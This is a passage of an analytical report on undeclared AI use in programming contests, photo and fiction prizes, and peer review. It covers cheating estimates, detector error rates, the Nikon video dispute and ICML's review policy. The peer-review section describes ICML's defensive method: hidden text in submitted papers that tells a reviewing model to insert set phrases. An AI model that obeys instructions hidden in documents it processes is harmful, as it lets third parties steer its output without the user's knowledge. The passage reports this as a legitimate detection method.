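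Cheating may be rarer among the best contestants, who have less need of help and more reputation to lose, but the checks may also work less well at the top. Stewards of other platforms told the researchers that their AI detectors mainly cover beginner divisions. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Codeforces catches 50% of cheats in the lower divisions and 5% in Division 1, with no false positives. A removal rate of 2.5% in the lower divisions would then mean a prevalence of 5%, and a rate of 0.18% in Division 1 would mean 3.6%. Cheating would be only about 1.4 times as common in the lower divisions, despite a fourteenfold difference in removal rates. The researchers were unable to interview Codeforces' own stewards, who might have known more about the real figures.

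The logs also don't record why Codeforces removed a participant. The study counts participants whom it removed from the standings and who had at least one submission marked as skipped. Either copying from a friend or using a chatbot can lead to this.

Removal rates did not jump after Codeforces announced its AI rule in September 2024, and they fell slightly in Divisions 2 and 3. AI use may still have risen. The rule probably deterred some people while better models made cheating more tempting to others, and the site may have caught a smaller share of cheaters. It is impossible to separate these effects using removal rates alone.

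Pan and colleagues therefore looked for changes in how people work. After the rule, the share of accepted programs written in Python rose markedly across the divisions, although C++ remained dominant. AI use could explain the rise, but so could newcomers who learned Python at school. Counting Python programs would also miss many AI users, since a model can write C++ just as easily. In *CodeElo* (2025), a system for giving AI models Codeforces ratings, every model tested in both languages did better in C++.

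The timing of accepted submissions also changed. For each contestant with at least three, the researchers divided the standard deviation of the gaps between them by the average gap. Gaps of 7, 28 and 55 minutes give a score of about 0.65, while perfectly regular gaps give zero. The number of contestants scoring below 0.2 grew sharply in Division 2, Division 4 and the site's educational rounds. Tens of thousands of cases fell below 0.05, a regularity that looks more like a script's than a person's.

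Some of these cases must be luck. A contestant with three accepted submissions has only two gaps between them. If people solved problems at random moments, roughly one such contestant in 20 to 30 would score below 0.05. If half a million participations were of this kind (an invented figure), chance alone would produce around 20,000 cases. The growth is harder to explain by luck, but the reported rise is in the number of people, so it could partly reflect more people entering.

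They do not treat either measure as proof against an individual. The measures also cannot show what share of contestants used AI, because nobody knows how many AI users write Python or solve at regular intervals, or how many honest contestants do. Judging by the logs, working habits seem to have changed while removals stayed flat, which is some evidence that removals miss much of the undeclared AI use.

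### The "Goodbye 2025" claim

Contestants sometimes make their own estimates from the standings. After the Codeforces round Goodbye 2025, one user's rank improved from 3,141 to 3,017 when the site removed other entrants. ink65536 (2026) concluded in *Goodbye 2025* that 124 of the top 3,000 contestants, or 4.13%, had "relied on AI to generate solutions".

The arithmetic is nearly right. The 124 people were among the 3,140 ahead of the user, or 3.9% of them. A commenter moved from 604th to 568th, so about 6% of the people above that commenter had gone. If both changes came from the same removals, the share removed was about 6% above the commenter and 3.5% between the commenter and the user. The share could be higher near the top because successful cheating moves people up the standings, or because the leaders were checked more closely.

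The post gives no evidence that AI was the cause. Codeforces normally runs a plagiarism detector within days of a contest and later recalculates the ratings, according to *Things you should know before you discuss cheating*, a guide posted on the site. That procedure removes people who shared code, however they got it. A change in rank therefore shows roughly how many people the site removed, not how many used AI or cheated. Fewer than 124 contestants could have used AI if most of those removed had copied from other people, or many more if the detector missed most AI programs.

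### Comparing online results with supervised ones

Supervised contests make it possible to estimate undeclared AI use without catching anyone. If AI is helping people who enter contests from home, their scores should rise while scores in supervised contests stay roughly the same.

Undeclared AI use seems to have raised the cutoff for Canada's Repêchage, a take-home test that can lead to a place on the country's mathematics olympiad team. *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?* (Bradford, 2026) reports that the score needed to advance reached full marks for the first time, and that the test was ended because of concern about cheating. Bradford, a high-school student in New York, writes that performance in supervised contests has been more or less unaffected. This is an observer's impression, and an unusually easy paper could also have raised the cutoff. The cutoff doesn't show how many of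 the students with perfect scores had help.

Pan and colleagues suggest comparing each contestant's online rating with their supervised results. If someone's online rating jumped by 500 points while their supervised results stayed low, the platform would review the account. However, most online contestants never enter a supervised final, and some people do worse in an exam hall.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) links online and supervised records on a larger scale to study how AI affects learning. It follows 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025. Of these, 2,480 also appear on the rosters of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) or the International Olympiad in Informatics, whose finals are normally held in person and without AI. The other 7,939 were active users who had reached a rating of at least 1,400.

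Yao could not observe AI use directly and looked instead for signs of it in people's practice submissions. Someone who gets programs from a model should solve more problems at the first attempt, need fewer attempts per problem, and make fewer quick retries after a failure. Yao combined these into one score, the "AI-prompt signature". Codeforces allows AI in practice, so a high score is not evidence of breaking a rule. Yao did not estimate how many people cheated.

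Among users not on the rosters, those with a signature one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release. This difference is modest, since the average gain across all users was about 300 points. Among users on the rosters, the difference was close to zero. The contrast between the groups was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it partly depends on who remained active enough to be included. When Yao relaxed the activity requirement, roster users with stronger signatures also gained less.

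The pattern was the reverse among recent ICPC finalists, meaning those who had entered their first rated contest after GitHub Copilot appeared in June 2021. The further their practice had shifted towards the signature, the more problems their teams solved at the finals. Compared with the trend among finalists who had started before 2019, a shift one standard deviation larger went with about 0.16 more problems solved, on an average of 4.8. This contrast was also statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the result for recent finalists alone narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). It rests on 67 people, each credited with the score of a three-person team.

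Yao argues that qualifying rounds without AI exclude people who let it replace their practice and admit those who learn from it. This would explain both results, but the two ways of using AI were inferred in the study, not observed. University coaching might also explain why practice style predicts ratings less well for people on the rosters.

The signature may also reflect AI use only partly or not at all. It is stronger among people who joined Codeforces later, but contestants' habits did not change abruptly when ChatGPT appeared. People who joined between 2019 and June 2021, before either tool was released, succeeded on their first attempt as often as later arrivals did at the same stage of their careers. The newest and oldest groups did not differ on the easiest problems, where AI was most likely to give a correct first answer, and differed most on fairly hard ones. Yao acknowledges that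 a gradual change in habits could explain these findings as well as AI use does.

Organisers should therefore be wary of using such a pattern to find cheats, because it could flag people who practise with AI, as the rules allow, and do well without it in a supervised final.

### How hidden AI use distorts ratings

The harm done by undeclared AI entries depends on more than how common they are. They distort ratings most when a strong system plays through a low-rated account, because the results then differ most from what the rating formula predicts.

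An honest contestant rated 1,900 might face 400 accounts that are rated 1,400 but use AI to perform at 2,600. At their listed rating, each account has about a 5% chance of finishing ahead of the honest contestant, so the formula predicts that 21 will. At 2,600, the chance is 98%, and about 393 finish ahead. The honest contestant ends up roughly 370 places below the predicted rank despite performing as well as usual.

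Suppose the field also contains 5,000 honest people rated 1,600. The contestant should come about 777th but comes 1,149th. Under the formula, someone rated about 1,817 would normally finish there, so the performance looks about 80 points worse than it was. The contestant's rating then drops, unless the site later removes the accounts and recalculates.

A contestant rated 2,800 would lose only about 96 places to the same accounts, but this could mean finishing 100th instead of fourth.

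If an AI-assisted account keeps playing at 2,600, its rating eventually reaches that level and the formula's predictions improve. Honest contestants then lose fewer points to it, although it still ranks above them. The problem recurs with each new account. One steward told Pan and colleagues that the platform could catch 200 AI cheats in an evening and see them return the next week under new names.

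### Codeforces ratings for AI models

AI developers often quote a Codeforces rating to show how well a model programs. The model doesn't have to enter a live contest, because testers can give it problems from past rounds, work out where it would have finished among the human contestants, and find the rating that matches that place.

Undeclared AI entries in those standings would make a model look weaker than it is, at least until the ratings of the accounts using AI rise to match their performance. In the example above, a model that performs like an honest person rated 1,900 would also finish behind most of the 400 accounts and receive a rating of about 1,817.

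Codeforces ratings are relative, so they would stay the same if everyone improved equally. In the long term, if a large part of the field came to rely on AI, an honest contestant would have to perform better to keep a rating of 1,900. A model with that rating would then no longer be equal to a 1,900-rated human of 2021. Nobody appears to have measured how far this has gone, and the answer depends on how many contestants use AI, which organisers cannot observe.

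Differences in testing can matter more. DeepSeek first reported a rating of 2,029 for its R1 model, but a later report gave the same version 1,530. In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested five models from 2025 on problems from 37 recent contests to see how such gaps arise.

They first changed the order in which a model's attempts counted. Wrong submissions are penalized, so a model gets a better result if its successful program is counted before its failures. Changing the order shifted a model's rating in a single contest by up to 394 points, but the typical effect was much smaller. For DeepSeek v3.1, it averaged 17 points with three attempts per problem and 70 points with nine.

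The choice of contests mattered more. DeepSeek v3.1 scored 2,070 in Division 2 but only 948 in Division 4, even though Division 4 has easier problems. Results also changed when the same test was repeated. MiniMax-M2's average rating over eight contests was 1,832 in one run and 1,483 in another.

These figures are the largest the researchers found, and their method may have added some error. Codeforces keeps its official tests private, so they had AI write many of the test cases and, for some problems, the programs that checked the answers. The comparison between divisions used only two contests from each. Even so, a developer could choose favourable settings and truthfully report a much higher number.

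Averaging over more contests reduces the effect of random variation. *CodeElo* found that most models' ratings had a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points between contests, but that averaging over 54 contests reduced the uncertainty to about 50 points. Averaging does not correct a bias present in every contest, such as AI entries in the human standings or a generous rule for counting attempts.

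The method is also limited when it rates winners, which matters now that OpenAI's agent has beaten every human finalist at AtCoder. A winning system has nobody above it, so its rating depends on the size and strength of the field. Under Zheng and colleagues' method, first place among 500 people rated 1,600 gives a rating of about 2,680, and first place among 5,000 such people gives about 3,080. The same system could win both contests with the same programs, and the 400-point difference would come entirely from the number of people it beat.

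## Judging a suspected entry in art, photography and fiction prizes

An organiser can't tell which entries used AI from an estimate that 5% of them did. In a programming contest, someone who suspects a program can compare it with thousands of others that solve the same problem, but a photograph or story has no equivalent set for comparison. Disputes also tend to start after the organiser has announced the prize, when wrongly disqualifying or clearing the winner would be a public mistake.

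An inquiry normally begins when someone complains and the organiser checks the contest's rules. The organiser then asks for source files or drafts, consults experts, hears the entrant, and announces a decision with reasons. In autumn 2026 Nikon took most of these steps over one disputed video and reached opposite conclusions within a few weeks.

### The complaint

The video had won Small World in Motion, Nikon's yearly contest for films taken through a microscope. Ning Xu, an optical engineer at Tsinghua University in China, made it. According to the caption, it showed cilia in the airway of a child with primary ciliary dyskinesia (PCD). Cilia are tiny hairs that sweep mucus out of the lungs, and in this rare genetic disease they don't beat properly. On 16 September, CNN presented the video as genuine in Finlay and Reck's *Astonishing footage of abnormal cell movement in lungs* (2026).

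Within two days, specialists were publicly questioning what the video showed. Robert Hirst, lead scientist at a PCD diagnosis centre in Leicester, was among the first to say that AI had made it. He told Khedkar (2026), in *Nikon Disqualifies Winning Video Over AI Use After Weeks of Controversy*, that he had spent 20 years diagnosing the disease from the speed, structure and length of patients' cilia and the shape of their cells. He said the video looked nothing like those samples. Former judges of the contest also raised doubts.

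It is not very surprising that the jury missed this, because a person can be well qualified to judge the contest without ever having seen a diseased airway cell. Nikon's *Small World in Motion* page describes the judges as authorities on photography and photomicrography who score originality, informational content, technical proficiency and visual impact.

The judges in Hohhot had less excuse, since viewers could spot the garbled lettering without special knowledge. 徐 reports that the picture had won a round of the city's 2025 series, but the dispute did not peak until July 2026. Global Times reports that the organiser conceded the case had exposed shortcomings in its oversight and judging standards.

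The organiser could check both complaints because they were about features of the work itself. A complaint that a work just "looks like AI" is much harder to investigate.

### Reading the rule

A complaint can be true without showing that anyone broke a rule. For example, proof of AI use would not have settled whether the ram picture at the Maryland State Fair broke the rules, because its category allowed "embellished" pictures, as Bensimon reports.

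Such disputes go back at least to 2022. TechSpot recounts that an image made with the AI generator Midjourney won a category at the Colorado State Fair that year. The entrant, Jason Allen, had named Midjourney on the entry, but the judges did not realise it was an AI program. In 2023 Boris Eldagsen won a category of the Sony World Photography Awards with an AI-generated picture and refused the prize, saying he had wanted to find out whether contests were ready for such images. The organisers replied that he had told them about the AI beforehand and that they had considered the picture eligible. Both men had disclosed something, so the arguments were largely about whether the disclosure was clear enough and whether the category should have admitted the work at all.

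Contests have since written more explicit rules. In 2023, World Press Photo, which runs a leading news photography contest, banned AI-generated images and generative fill, a tool that paints new content into part of a picture. It allows AI tools for tasks such as reducing noise, as long as they don't add new information to the image or remove information the camera captured.

Nikon's rule for Small World in Motion was shorter. Nikon banned "AI generated videos" and reserved the right to ask for the original video. The rule left unclear whether entrants could submit a real recording that AI had partly redrawn. Xu said he had submitted such a recording, and Nikon at first accepted this defence. It told *The Scientist*, the magazine that published Khedkar's article, that Xu had used AI to enhance microscope data, "not for image generation from scratch", and that this complied with the rules.

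A "from scratch" criterion can miss a video that starts from a real recording but contains cells no microscope recorded. World Press Photo's test handles this better because it depends on whether the tool added information, however the picture began. It is still hard to apply in cases such as AI noise reduction, which guesses what a clean image would look like. That always adds a little information, so somebody has to decide how much to allow.

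Even Nikon's own contests have different rules on AI. The Nikon Photo Contest, which is for ordinary photographs and films, bans AI-generated work but expressly lets people edit their own pictures with AI. An entrant who knew that rule could easily have assumed it applied to microscope videos too.

If a contest has no AI rule, its general terms may still matter. Li Yunkai, a Beijing lawyer who specialises in AI and intellectual property, told 徐 in an interview that entering a generated image in a photography contest usually amounts to a false declaration even without an explicit ban. In his view, such contests are understood to be for human work. But he would not treat an entry as a breach if the rules only require originality and the entrant says that AI helped.

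### Source files and drafts

The most useful evidence in a photography case is usually the camera's RAW file, which holds the sensor's data before any editing and is much harder to fake convincingly than a finished picture. LCE Group's *AI-Generated Imagery Verification and Authenticity Policy* (2026), written for a British camera retailer's photography contest, calls a valid RAW file strong evidence that a photograph is authentic. The organisers may request one from any shortlisted entrant whose picture they suspect. They also check the data that cameras store with each picture, such as the lens, exposure and time, for contradictions. They do not treat missing data as proof of AI, because ordinary editing software often strips it out.

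CAPA, the Canadian Association for Photographic Art, requires photographers to keep their untouched originals and edit only copies. If a picture is in line for an award, the director of competitions can ask for the original and an account of how the photographer edited it. The organiser needs the account because the original proves that a photograph existed, but not how it became the competition entry.

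In Xu's case the equivalent was a greyscale recording, made before he added colour and rendered the regions beneath the cilia. Xu named it as the proper reference for how the cilia moved. Anyone who compared it with the winning video could have seen what the AI had added. Nikon had the right to request it, and said during its review that Xu was cooperating and had supplied technical documents. But according to Pleasantine Mill's call for signatures, *Please sign and share* (8 October 2026), the recording was still unavailable to outsiders three weeks after the prize.

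Nikon could have made this check before announcing anything. There were 347 entrants but only a few prizes, so asking the likely winners for their recordings would have taken little work. Any dispute would then have stayed private until Nikon had looked into it. Some Chinese photography contests already do this. 徐 describes one that requires an original file for entry to the final round.

Fiction writers have no evidence of authorship as strong as a photographer's RAW file. They may have dated drafts, a document's version history, notes, or emails to friends who read an early version. A gradual history with false starts and abandoned scenes is decent evidence of human work. However, a cheat can ask a model for three rough drafts as easily as for a finished story, and many honest writers overwrite the same file until it is done. A prize that wants to see drafts should say so before entrants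 start writing, because asking afterwards penalises honest writers who didn't keep them.

### Expert examination

Mill, Manion and colleagues (2026) set out the specialists' case against the Nikon video most fully in *Open letter to Nikon Small World in Motion*. Mill is a professor at the University of Edinburgh, and the other signatories include PCD researchers, doctors and heads of patients' charities.

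They pointed out that the cells were the wrong shape. Airway cells are columns, narrow at the base and broad at the top, where hundreds of cilia grow. The proportions were wrong too. A real airway cilium is about 6 to 7 micrometres long and the cell's nucleus about 8 to 10, so the cilium should be a little shorter than the nucleus. In the video, the cilia looked ten times longer than the blue shapes that viewers would take for nuclei. The video had no scale bar until 24 September, after people had complained.

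These errors show that the video misrepresented airway cells, but they don't show that AI generated all of it. Xu had said that the regions beneath the cilia were "rendered", so AI could have drawn the nuclei far too small beneath real cilia. Other observations are stronger evidence against his account. According to TechSpot, a University of Florida scientist described structures that "pop in and out of existence" and cilia that "appear from nowhere". Mill and colleagues also objected to the way the cilia moved, which Xu said AI had not altered.

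Ian Donovan, a doctoral student at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas, found what appeared to be an AI watermark in the source image. 三立新聞網's *Nikon攝影首獎爆造假爭議* (2026) identifies it as SynthID, an invisible signal that Google's AI tools add to their output. That would be strong evidence that a Google model had processed the image, and expertise in cell biology could not have provided it. But Google's tools can also mark a real picture edited with them, so the watermark doesn't establish whether the image was partly or entirely generated. The greyscale recording could have distinguished between the two.

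The signs in Dongguan were weaker still. Li reports that viewers suspected the prize-winning calligraphy because its characters were so uniform and its punctuation marks were identical. Handwriting would vary more, but the calligraphy's author said the lettering came from Photoshop. Any lettering made on a computer would have repeated marks, so the signs ruled out a brush but did not establish that AI was used.

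### How well people and detectors do

Few studies resemble a real prize jury's task. *Organic or Diffused* (Ha, Passananti and colleagues, 2024) compared automated detectors with ordinary people, professional artists and 13 artists experienced in spotting AI images. The best commercial detector and the experienced artists both did very well. The detector was easier to fool with deliberately altered images, while these artists more often mistook human work for AI.

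Experience with chatbots seems to help people a great deal in recognising AI-written text. In a 2025 study by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, five people who often used AI for writing judged 300 non-fiction articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. A literary jury might not do as well, because its members may never use a chatbot and strange phrasing is more common in fiction than in magazine articles.

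Detectors can also fail badly when someone trains the model further for the task. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had AI imitate well-known authors in short passages. The best detectors flagged 97% of the passages from models given only instructions and examples, but only 3% of those from models trained further on an author's complete works. All three studies used models that are now well behind the best ones, so a prize in late 2026 should not assume that the detectors' good results still hold.

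Even a good detector flags a fair number of innocent people when most entries are honest. Suppose a prize receives 1,000 entries, 5% of them made with AI, and uses a detector that catches 90% of AI work and wrongly flags 1% of human work. On average, it flags 45 of the 50 AI entries and 9.5 of the 950 human ones. If the prize accuses everyone who is flagged, it accuses about 55 people, and about 17% of them are innocent.

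That share changes a lot with the assumptions, as the table shows for the same 1,000 entries.

| AI entries in the field | Share of AI work caught | Share of human work flagged | AI entries flagged | Human entries flagged | Innocent share of the accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 1% | 45 | 9.5 | 17% |
| 10 | 90% | 1% | 9 | 9.9 | 52% |
| 50 | 90% | 0.1% | 45 | 0.95 | 2% |
| 50 | 3% | 1% | 1.5 | 9.5 | 86% |

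The last row uses the 3% figure from Chakrabarty and colleagues' specially trained model. If most cheats used such a model, a detector would catch hardly any of them and would still wrongly flag honest writers at the same rate.

A second kind of evidence reduces the number of wrongful disqualifications. Suppose the organiser asks all 55 flagged entrants for drafts, and that 80% of honest writers can produce convincing ones while 20% of AI users can fake them. Then 36 AI users and about two honest writers would fail to produce convincing drafts. Disqualifying only those people would cut wrongful disqualifications from nine or ten to about two, but would let nine more AI users through. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that honest writers whom the detector flags are as likely as others to have kept drafts.

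LCE Group allows detector results only as supporting evidence. It decides cases on the balance of probabilities, so guilt must be more likely than innocence. In the first row of the table, 83% of the accused are guilty, so a flag alone would meet that standard, but the contest would wrong one accused person in six. Much of the protection for entrants therefore comes from the ban on relying on a detector alone.

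### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

In May 2026 readers began to accuse winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, citing the style of the stories and the output of AI detectors. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, then said that its authors had not used AI.

*Like sunrise over a sink*, a blog post by Werdmuller (21 May 2026), illustrates how the suspicion arose. Werdmuller warned that a false positive would be harmful, but thought that one winning story certainly looked generated. He quoted the line "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink" and another about a woman whose walk "made benches become men". He added that the story's author had almost no online presence apart from a LinkedIn account that promoted AI, and that the author's photograph was AI-generated.

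None of this is strong evidence about the story. The similes are odd, but people wrote odd similes long before chatbots, and a prize jury may well like them. New writers often have little presence online. If the photograph was generated, somebody was willing to use AI for a portrait, but many people would do that without letting it write their fiction. The points also aren't independent in the way that a watermark and an anatomical error are. Once readers suspect an author, they look for more reasons, and they start to count an interest in AI that would otherwise have meant nothing to them.

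Winners are especially exposed to this because, of all the stories entered, only theirs had crowds of strangers searching them for the strangest sentence. Detectors add to the problem. If humans wrote all 25 stories on the prize's final shortlist, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human stories would still have a 22% chance of flagging at least one of them. Anyone could run the test and post the result, and people would be much less likely to share clean results.

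Werdmuller also wondered whether the prize had used AI to sift its entries, because research on hiring had found that models tend to favour CVs written by AI. He offered this as speculation, and it does not fit The Free Press's account, in which people selected the entries.

The foundation's statement is not proof either, and its weight depends on what the foundation examined. Drafts and a long conversation with each author would be stronger evidence than a signed assurance. Still, it was up to the accusers to prove that the authors had cheated, and style and detector scores were not enough to do so.

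### Hearing the entrant

An entrant can explain things that an expert can only guess at, and may have a good answer. In a LinkedIn post that he later deleted, Xu said he had used AI in post-processing to make features of the greyscale images easier to see, but that AI had not generated the video, the cilia or their movement. 三立新聞網 reported on 3 October that he denied using AI at all and attributed the result to super-resolution microscopy and colouring. He may have changed his story, or a reporter may have shortened "no AI generation" to "no AI". An organiser should therefore get the account in writing, including each processing step and the software used.

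Nikon gave Xu a hearing and involved both him and the judges in the second review. *Nikon disqualifies scientific photography contest winner over generative AI use* (2026), from bdnews24.com, reports that he cooperated and believed he had followed the rules. His belief is plausible given how little detail the rule contained, and Nikon agreed with him for a while.

The Dongguan organisers moved much faster, contacting the author and removing the work from the list of winners on the day the dispute broke. They said an internal check had found that AI made the work, but 徐's report does not describe the check. Acting quickly limits an organiser's embarrassment but leaves the entrant little time to find old files.

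Under LCE Group's policy, entrants may appeal by sending original files or records of their editing. But if the organisers think a picture is probably AI-generated, they may also keep it out of the gallery or take it down without telling the entrant, who then may not know there is a decision to appeal.

### The decision and the reasons

Nikon had reopened the case by 1 October, according to TechRadar's *Nikon says it's 'carefully re-reviewing' prize-winning microscope video amid AI allegations*. It also changed the caption to acknowledge the post-processing. Mill and colleagues dated their letter 6 October and planned to send it a week later with a list of signatures. They asked Nikon for the greyscale recording, the full methods and a reasoned decision, and wanted it to withdraw the award if the recording could not support the video.

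Nikon decided before the letter was due to go out. On 9 October it announced that the video "did not comply with the competition rules regarding generative AI". First place went to Nguyen Nam Nhat of Vietnam for a film of a roundworm and a single-celled organism. By then, the press around the world had been showing the original winner for more than three weeks.

Nikon decided only whether the video was eligible and said it was not judging Xu's intent, scientific work or reputation. This was fair to Xu and made the decision easier to defend, because an organiser can disqualify a video if it knows what is in it, but needs to know how the entrant understood the rule as well before calling them a cheat.

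The announcement gave no technical reasons, and a spokesperson declined to give Khedkar any details of the checks, so it is unclear why Nikon changed its mind. It may have found that AI generated more of the video than Xu had said, or it may have accepted his account and decided that rendering the cells was already too much. If the second explanation is right, a common kind of processing could now be forbidden for next year's entrants. Contest Watchers' *Nikon Small World 2027 Photomicrography and Video Competition* (2026), a listing published on 2 November, again describes AI-generated work as ineligible without explaining how it differs from enhancement. Nikon has promised to revisit its rules, and entries close on 30 April 2027.

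Some organisers say even less. In January 2026 viewers accused the winner of a photography contest run by a brand of the Chinese hotel group Huazhu of using AI. 徐 reports that customer service said the picture broke the originality rule and that the company had cancelled the result, but the organiser never publicly confirmed whether AI had made it. The organiser's silence, even if kindly meant, leaves the photographer suspected of using AI, which the organiser has not alleged, and leaves other entrants unsure what the rule forbids.

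LCE Group's reviewers can classify a picture as authentic, likely AI-generated or "indeterminate", meaning there isn't enough evidence to decide. They may still decline an indeterminate entry. That is defensible before a shortlist comes out, when they can reject a picture without accusing anyone. But after a public award, it would be hard to justify withdrawing a prize on evidence that the organiser itself calls insufficient.

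A useful statement of reasons could be short. It would name the rule, list the files the reviewers saw, describe what they found and say what they could not establish. If Xu and the patient's family had agreed, Nikon could have ended most of the argument by publishing a few seconds of the greyscale recording beside the winning video.

People who lost a place to an AI entry have few other remedies. Li Yunkai told 徐 that an organiser can usually revoke the award and reclaim the money, and may seek damages from someone who knowingly signed a false declaration. A rival would have to prove an actual loss and that the AI entry caused it, which is difficult when the jury might have chosen someone else anyway.

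### What a winning AI entry proves

A win by an AI entry shows that one jury preferred at least one piece of AI work, chosen by a person, to the other entries. That result is informative, especially when the field was strong and the judges looked closely. People often cite these cases as evidence for the broader claim that AI can now match artists or photographers.

A win is very weak evidence of the usual quality of AI work, because nobody sees the attempts that the entrant threw away. Allen told the US Copyright Office that he had revised his instructions to Midjourney at least 624 times. He won the prize for one picture, made at the end of a process to which his own taste contributed a good deal. Nobody counts the AI entries that other contests rejected in the first round, either.

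A win is sometimes better evidence about the judging than about the AI. The Hohhot jury overlooked such obvious flaws that it may not have examined any entry very carefully. In Nikon's case, it is unknown how much of the work AI did, so the prize cannot show whether a model produced a convincing film of living cells or only coloured one in badly.

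## Undisclosed AI in academic peer review

Academic conferences, like prize competitions, may receive entries made with undeclared AI, but their reviewers may also use AI without disclosing it. A researcher may submit a paper that a model largely wrote, and a referee may paste the same paper into a chatbot and return the answer as their own opinion.

In computer science, conferences publish full papers and can carry as much prestige as journals. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted 6,552 of 24,661 submissions in 2026. Several reviewers read each paper, score it from 1 to 6 and write a report. An area chair supervises the reviewers, leads their discussion and recommends a decision. Senior area chairs check that decisions are consistent, and the programme chairs make the final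 decisions.

Many of the reviewers are also competitors. ICML requires submitters to nominate a qualified author of each paper as a "reciprocal reviewer", who must referee other people's work. These reviewers are unpaid, but the organisers can reject a careless reviewer's own paper.

An undeclared AI paper may still be worth publishing, since a correct theorem is correct no matter who found it. It misleads mainly as evidence about its authors, whose jobs and grants depend on such papers. Undeclared AI reviews do a different kind of harm, because if two of a paper's four reviewers consult the same model, the area chair may count one opinion twice.

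### Estimating AI text in a whole set of reviews

Researchers can estimate how much of a large set of reviews was written by AI without judging any single review. They start with reviews from before ChatGPT and reviews they have had a model write. Some words are much more common in the model's reviews.

As an invented example, suppose "commendable" appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of AI sentences. If it appears in 2% of sentences in this year's reviews, the best-fitting mix is 90% human text and 10% AI text, because 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. This is the prevalence correction used earlier for cheating checks, applied to words.

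One word gives a fragile estimate, so researchers use many. For each sentence i, they work out how probable its words are under the human frequencies (Pi) and under the AI frequencies (Qi). If a is the AI share of the text, the probability of the sentence is

(1 − a) × Pi + a × Qi

They then choose the value of a that makes the whole collection most probable. The method can't reliably identify who used AI. In the example, only 55% of the sentences containing "commendable" came from a model, so accusing their authors would be wrong nearly half the time.

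Liang and colleagues made the best-known estimate of this kind in 2024. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) reports their estimate that AI had changed 6.5% to 16.9% of review text beyond simple writing updates across four conferences held in 2023 and 2024. An estimate of 10% could mean that a tenth of reviewers had AI write their entire reviews or that every reviewer had it write a tenth of the text.

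The method also assumes that people's own vocabulary has stayed the same. If reviewers had picked up "commendable" from reading chatbot prose, and now used it in 1.5% of the sentences they wrote themselves, the estimate in the example would fall from 10% to about 5%. Newer models may overuse different words, so researchers have to keep updating the AI collection.

### Why estimates for ICLR 2026 differ so much

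Newer estimates mostly come from running a detector on each review and counting the ones it flags. Pangram Labs, which sells such a detector, flagged 21% of the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) as entirely AI-generated. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) gives the total as 75,800 reviews, so the detector flagged about 16,000.

Saha and colleagues tested Pangram and four other detectors on reviews of known origin. They took human reviews from 2017 and earlier, and had models write new reviews of the same papers or polish the old ones. Pangram caught 98.3% of the fully AI-generated reviews and flagged none of the untouched human ones, but it classed 3.1% of the polished human reviews as AI-generated. GPTZero caught 95.8%, and wrongly flagged 1% of the human reviews and 3.4% of the polished ones. Both companies may have trained their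 detectors on these old human reviews, which would inflate the results.

Misclassified AI-polished reviews can't explain most of the 21%. Even if AI had polished all the other ICLR reviews, an error rate of 3.1% would account for only about 2.5 percentage points, leaving a corrected share of around 19%.

The greater uncertainty comes from reviews in which a person supplied the criticisms and a model wrote the prose. Saha and colleagues simulated these by having models expand lists of key points, averaging 163 words, into reviews averaging 679 words. Detectors may label such a review fully AI-generated even though a person made the judgements. Saha and colleagues therefore think the 21% figure is probably too high.

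*Sem-Detect* (2026), which presents a detector designed to work on meaning, supports that suspicion. On reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers, Pangram's EditLens model classed 24% as AI-generated, 32% as refined by AI and 44% as human. Sem-Detect's figures were 5%, 61% and 34%. The true origin of these reviews is unknown, so the comparison can't show which detector is right. The two detectors agree much more closely on how many reviews involved AI at all (56% and 66%) than on how many were written entirely by AI.

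### ICML's ban and its permissive policy

ICML banned AI in reviewing in 2025. In 2026 it ran two policies at once. According to its *LLM Policy*, this was partly to respect authors who did not want their papers fed to a model. The conservative policy banned AI, while the permissive one let reviewers use it to understand a paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper, find its strengths and weaknesses, or draft the review.

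Of the main-track papers, 29% came from authors who insisted on the ban. Reviewers could also state a preference, and the organisers assigned the ban only to those who had chosen it or said either policy was fine.

To find breaches, the organisers hid text in the papers, visible to a model but not to a person, that told the model to include two randomly chosen phrases in its review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) reports that most models did so more than 80% of the time in tests before the deadline. The chance of wrongly flagging even one of the reviews covered by the ban was about 1 in 10,000, and a person checked every flagged case.

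ICML's organisers flagged 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. They deleted those reviews and rejected the 497 papers connected with the 398 reciprocal reviewers in the group. Of the 506 people, 51 had used AI in more than half of their reviews, so the organisers deleted all their reviews and removed them from the reviewer pool. Some of these 51 may not have had a paper for ICML to reject.

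This evidence was much stronger than a detector score, and the accused had accepted the rule in advance. The penalty was still harsh on co-authors, who lost their paper because of a review they may have known nothing about. The organisers said they were judging only whether the reviewers had broken the agreement, not their intentions or the quality of the flagged reviews.

The check missed most of the AI use that reviewers later admitted. In Kim and colleagues' anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of respondents who had reviewed under the ban said they had used AI. The survey excluded people whom ICML had already caught. Roughly 11,000 reviewers worked under the ban, so if the respondents were typical, the organisers caught fewer than one in five of those who broke it. Agarwal and colleagues had warned that the method might catch only the most careless reviewers, who gave a model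 the whole paper and copied its answer. The method was also public knowledge for almost the entire review period.

Kim and colleagues also ran Pangram on a sample of reviews. It classed only 52% of reviews for papers under the ban as human-written. Many reviewers may have used AI without admitting it, or Pangram may make more mistakes on recent reviews than on those from 2017.

| Reviews | Method | What it counts | Estimate |
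|---|---|---|---|
| Four conferences, 2023–24 | Word frequencies | Text that AI substantially changed | 6.5–16.9% |
| ICLR 2026, all reviews | Pangram | Fully AI-generated reviews | 21% |
| ICLR 2026, about 600 papers | EditLens | Fully AI-generated reviews | 24% |
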